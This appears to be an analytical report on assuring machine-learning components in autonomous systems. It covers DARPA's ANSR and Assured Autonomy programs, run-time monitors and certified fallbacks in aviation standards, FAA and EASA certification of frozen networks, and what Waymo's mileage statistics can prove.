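In June 2022 DARPA asked for proposals for a new program, which it described in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). The document is unsigned, but Neema was the program manager. According to a biography in *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense*, on the security research website SoS-VO, he "conceived, developed, and managed" both ANSR and Assured Autonomy.

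DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitoring and recovery methods, and a framework for assurance cases. It said that monitoring and recovery keep a system safe, but that frequent use of the fallback "compromises the ability to accomplish the mission". Engineers could find defects in a network faster than before but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work, so the learned component itself had to improve.

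The taxiing results support both complaints. Extra pictures of the runway crossing made TaxiNet worse overall, and even the best version failed 14% of its 30-second runs. If a five-minute taxi were equivalent to ten independent runs and a monitor caught every failure, the aircraft would have only a 22% chance (0.86¹⁰) of finishing without an intervention. Real taxiing would go better, since the simulated runs often started well off the centerline, but the calculation shows how quickly interventions add up.

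Imperfect monitors cause unnecessary stops. Asaadi and colleagues tested one version of the taxiing system in a simulated overcast midday, where the network detected only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was more than two meters off the centerline. Their probability model detected 99% of them but also wrongly flagged 20% of the moments when the aircraft was within the limit. The researchers had already set the alarm threshold partly to keep the aircraft from stopping too often.

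DARPA's statement that monitoring "ensures operational safety" goes further than the evidence. The demonstrations were reported without failure rates, and conformal prediction doesn't limit missed failures. The argument about missions still holds, because a machine that often needs its fallback also gives an imperfect monitor more chances to miss a failure. Improving the network would make the machine safer and more useful.

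ANSR's proposed remedy was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. In the method DARPA sketched, training alternates between adjusting the network to fit the data and searching for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data. In use, the answer has to agree with both the network and that combination. For the taxiing aircraft, a law of motion could rule out an estimate that it had moved four meters sideways between two video frames.

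DARPA cited a few early results. In one, a system learned to control a machine through a small, checkable program and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were, with accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases. ANSR was meant to improve performance tenfold over existing baselines and to lose less than 5% of that performance when testers altered the scene. DARPA planned to test it on a drone that would survey a crowded city without a pilot.

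Rules can't repair every error in perception, though. A verified rule to brake for pedestrians doesn't help if the network labels a pedestrian a mailbox, unless other information, such as the object's movement, contradicts the label.

Neema's own published remarks on ANSR are much more general. *DARPA Seeking Proposals for ANSR Program to Improve Trustworthy AI* (McCormick, 2022) quotes him as saying that new approaches would help assure that autonomous systems "operate safely and perform as intended". He did not mention fallback. He left DARPA in September 2022, before the research was due to start in January 2023.

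### Cyber-defense agents at Vanderbilt

Neema kept run-time checks in his later work. At Vanderbilt he joined a project sponsored by the National Security Agency to build software agents that defend computer networks. The agents choose their next action using behavior trees, which are branching sets of explicit rules, and some of the branches contain learned components. An agent might isolate an infected computer or restore it to a known safe state.

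According to SoS-VO, Xenofon Koutsoukos led the project in its first year with Neema as a co-leader, and the team developed checks that detect when a situation differs from the training data and then trigger safe actions. Neema took over when Koutsoukos left for DARPA. By then the team was also trying to predict an attacker's strategy during the attack, so that the defending agent could base its response on the prediction.

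Cyber-defense is a hard test for these methods. An attacker can change tactics on purpose, which breaks the assumption of exchangeable data, and shutting down a computer for safety may interrupt the work the agent is supposed to protect. The team reported better robustness and generalization in simulation, but its public progress reports contain no figures. A related 2025 Vanderbilt paper, which doesn't list Neema as an author, combined a neurosymbolic controller for a small drone with software that calculates in real time which positions the drone could reach. SoS-VO reports that this combination outperformed existing methods while keeping the drone safe.

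### Scaling and assurance

The 2022 call also rejected training larger models on more data, the main alternative way to improve learned components. It described this trend as "not sustainable" because of the computing power and data it requires, and as unsuitable for military users who often have little of either.

In 2025, Neema and seven co-authors defended a similar position in *PNAS Nexus*. Their paper, *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), repeats the ANSR call's description of neural network training almost word for word. This links Neema to the unsigned call but doesn't prove he wrote it. Like the call, the paper describes the growth of large models as unsustainable, but it now stresses energy use and the cost of training.

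The 2022 claim has held up poorly as a prediction that scaling would soon stop producing gains. Developers kept spending more on computing, and by December 2026 their best models were solving famous open problems in mathematics and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The complaint about how much computing models need still has some force, because a drone can't carry a data center and may lose its connection to one.

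Velasquez and colleagues offer some evidence that explicit knowledge can reduce the data and computation needed for training. They describe a system that combines neural networks with equations from physics to predict the motion of an off-road vehicle. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. However, the system relies on known equations of vehicle motion, and nobody has equations for what a pedestrian looks like. Velasquez and colleagues call scale and symbols complementary, a milder position than their title suggests. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs, and point to large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

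The success of large models leaves open whether anyone can assure them. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small, trusted program can check every step before anyone relies on the proof, however unreliable the model is. But a vision network on a moving aircraft produces a new estimate many times a second, and no program can check each one against a specification of what a runway looks like. A larger network might make fewer errors and so use its fallback less often, but it would be harder to verify because existing proof methods scale badly with network size. Small neurosymbolic models may therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on the price of computing.

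## How aviation, defense and self-driving cars have handled the same problem

In 2017, the year DARPA announced Neema's program, the international standards organization ASTM published F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. It described how to use monitoring and fallback to keep a drone safe when some of its software is too complex to certify.

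At Collins Aerospace, the standard influenced the program. Cofer's slides for Assured Autonomy start from the 2017 edition and replace the "complex function" with the neural network. The idea is older than both the standard and the program. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture and a 2013 Air Force study co-written by Koutsoukos, who later became Neema's colleague. Their history of the idea doesn't list Assured Autonomy.

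### A certified guard around an uncertified function

F3269 follows the Simplex design. The complex function stays uncertified, while the monitor, the switch and the fallback (called the recovery function) are certified. F3269 also calls for a certified input manager, which checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it. The monitor may watch the aircraft, the complex function or both.

Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the level that the complex function would have needed. If a network performs a level A function, all three must therefore meet level A.

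The guard must also cover every condition in which the network operates, with a monitor that can detect misbehavior there and a recovery function that works there. Suppose a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 30 meters of height to open. Even if the monitor detects misbehavior at 10 meters, the drone has no safe way to respond. The engineers must then add a recovery function that works below 30 meters or prevent the network from flying the drone that low.

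Unlike Neema's proposal, this design lets engineers replace the network without redoing most of the safety argument, provided the safety claim depends only on the guard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition, allows such upgrades after certification and aims to minimize changes to the approval. One of its appendices covers a neural network that adapts while it controls a drone. A guarded function can thus keep changing, which Neema said the old methods couldn't handle.

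It is hard to build a guard that is easier to verify than the network, as Cofer also recognized. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that simple range checks may not show whether a network's output is safe, while more elaborate monitoring is harder to verify.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has asked why a system that guarantees safe performance should be only the backup. The drone's parachute is only a backup because it can land the drone safely but can't deliver the parcel. In other cases the question is harder to answer, and if a simple system can do the whole job, the designer should probably leave out the network.

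### The industry's reply: freeze the network

Most aviation companies avoid Neema's objection in a simpler way, by training the network on the ground, testing it, and forbidding it to learn in flight. "Once the model is trained and verified, it's frozen," Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told an industry panel, as Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future*. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* call current certification "largely suitable" for such networks and reserve new regulatory approaches for systems that learn in operation.

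The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, makes the same distinction between "learned AI", fixed before use, and "learning AI", which changes in operation. Developers can assure a fixed network during design, and must do so again for each new version. For systems that keep learning, the FAA suggests it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. This is close to continual assurance, but the agency called it a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

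*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report from two months earlier, lists the evidence that a fixed network would need for certification. Engineers must show that the training data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and that the network can handle disturbed and unfamiliar inputs. They must also measure the network's performance during development, after training, and again after converting it into the program that runs on the aircraft, because the conversion can change its behavior. The report doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger.

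Collins has taken one network through part of the process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The FAA approved a document setting out how Collins could show that the network meets the rules. This is progress, but Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is only level D, the pilot can ignore the advice, and engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the algorithm.

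### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for certifying learned components. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019. The standard is numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target date of December 31.

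The first edition will cover only networks that were trained on labeled examples and don't adapt in operation. It also goes no higher than level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This description mostly rules out treating approval as provisional, as Neema wanted engineers to do.

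The European regulator, EASA, has set similar initial limits. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. A status paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a September conference lists the first proposal and a June draft of further guidance, but not the second proposal.

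The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap scheduled policy papers on particular uses for early 2026 and gave no date for broader guidance. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also dislikes the joint standard's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the deployed network itself. In its 2017 announcement, DARPA drew a similar contrast between Neema's approach and standards that prescribe a process. Cofer worked on Neema's program and co-wrote the report with Bezzecchi, but nothing in it suggests that the FAA got the idea from Neema.

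### What freezing leaves unanswered

Freezing a network addresses Neema's complaint about systems that learn and evolve, but not his concern about a changing environment. The taxiing network didn't learn during its tests, yet the aircraft's shadow still caused it to make errors. A guarantee of the same output for the same input is also less useful for a network that processes camera images than for a cruise-altitude calculator, because a camera almost never takes the same picture twice.

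The FAA expects developers to consider every operating condition a network will meet in its lifetime. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's in-service safety program deals with the change, as it would for any other equipment. Such programs are good at finding problems that build up slowly across a fleet. Suppose new runway lights cause an error in one landing out of 10,000, and the fleet makes 5,000 landings a day. Engineers would see an error about every two days and could soon find the cause. Relying on errors in service to reveal the problem would be acceptable if the network only gave advice, but not if each error sent an aircraft off the runway.

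Neema's monitors are meant to act during the flight, before the first accident. Some specialists who work with frozen networks want the same thing. At the industry panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation said that learned modules need guardrails that detect faults, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) wrote that engineers must validate assumptions about the environment "at design time and during operations". This matches Neema's idea of conditional evidence, although she doesn't cite him. EASA likewise suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect "data drift" after deployment.

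For functions at levels C and D, freezing combined with fleet monitoring may well be enough, largely because failures at those levels can do only limited harm. The reply is weakest for the machines that worried Neema most, which have no human to step in and can kill people when they fail. A frozen network doing such a job still needs a real-time guard. It doesn't necessarily need a dynamic assurance case, because the safety argument can stay the same while the guard checks that the argument's conditions hold. The FAA's roadmap discusses assurance cases but doesn't call for software that re-evaluates them in flight.

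Updates are a further problem. Durand wants a "sweet spot" between fixed and self-learning systems, where companies could periodically improve networks without full recertification. F3269 offers one way to do this, since the guard stays the same when the network changes. The FAA still insists on assurance for each new version, though it says the effort should be proportionate. Each applicant therefore has to settle with the agency how much work a guard would save.

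### The Pentagon's response

On May 9, 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office posted a notice about Neema's program. The office repeated DARPA's definition of continual assurance and said it expected the tools to be useful in both military and commercial products. The notice doesn't require any military program to use the tools or to monitor a learned component after deployment.

DARPA has meanwhile kept working on the learned components themselves. Its CLARA program, which took proposals in 2026, continues the direction of ANSR by combining machine learning with automated reasoning. Automated reasoning software draws conclusions from explicit rules in steps that a person or another program can check. Better proofs would leave less work for run-time monitors, but a proof holds only under its assumptions, and someone still has to check those assumptions where the machine operates.

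### What Waymo's mileage can prove

Self-driving cars are the most direct test of Neema's claim that proving safety by mileage is impractical. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

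Waymo can show this for injuries long before it can for deaths because injuries are much more common. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report gives 2013 American rates for both, which allow a rough comparison.

| | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 |
| Number expected in 270 million miles at that rate | 3 | 208 |
| Number expected if the rate were 82% lower | 0.5 | 37 |
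| RAND's test miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million |

The difference between 208 and 37 is far too large to be luck, because random variation in a count of 37 is only about six (√37) in either direction. The difference between three deaths and half a death could easily be luck, because 270 million miles is just short of the 275 million that RAND gives as the minimum even with no deaths. These numbers only illustrate the statistics, since Waymo counted crashes rather than injured people and used comparable drivers as its benchmark rather than the national average.

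Neema's figure of 11 billion miles now looks too pessimistic, because it applies to a car only 20% safer than a human driver. If Waymo's cars also cut deaths by 82%, driving 435 million miles would give the company about a 79% chance of showing that they beat the 2013 human rate. The test succeeds if the fleet has at most one death over that distance. At the human rate, there would be 4.7 deaths on average, and the chance of one or none would be e^(−4.7) × (1 + 4.7), or about 5%. At the lower rate, the average would be 0.85 deaths, and the chance of one or none would be about 79%.

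Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have. But the company collected most of those 270 million miles of results by running a service on public roads, so they weren't available when the first driverless ride was approved. Approval therefore had to rest on other evidence and on watching what happened next, which fits Neema's description of assurance as provisional at design time.

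The record is also an average over past roads and software versions, so it may be a poor guide to an unusual scene or a new release. In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

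Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so the incident would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. A few million more miles like it could even improve the average injury-crash rate. But driving around police who are holding back traffic is dangerous, and regulators need reports of such behavior as well as crash statistics. The car also needs some way to detect that it has left the conditions its evidence covers, since whatever checks these cars had on board did not keep them out of the closure.

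The response resembled continual assurance at the scale of a fleet. The evidence for the cars' safety had weakened on freeways but not on city streets, so California and Waymo withdrew them only from freeways. People made that decision after the event, whereas Neema wanted software to make such decisions during operation. Stopping, the usual fallback for a car, can also be dangerous on a freeway. Even after the cause is known, a repair may take time. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that, as of November 30, one of the company's two recalls still had no fix.
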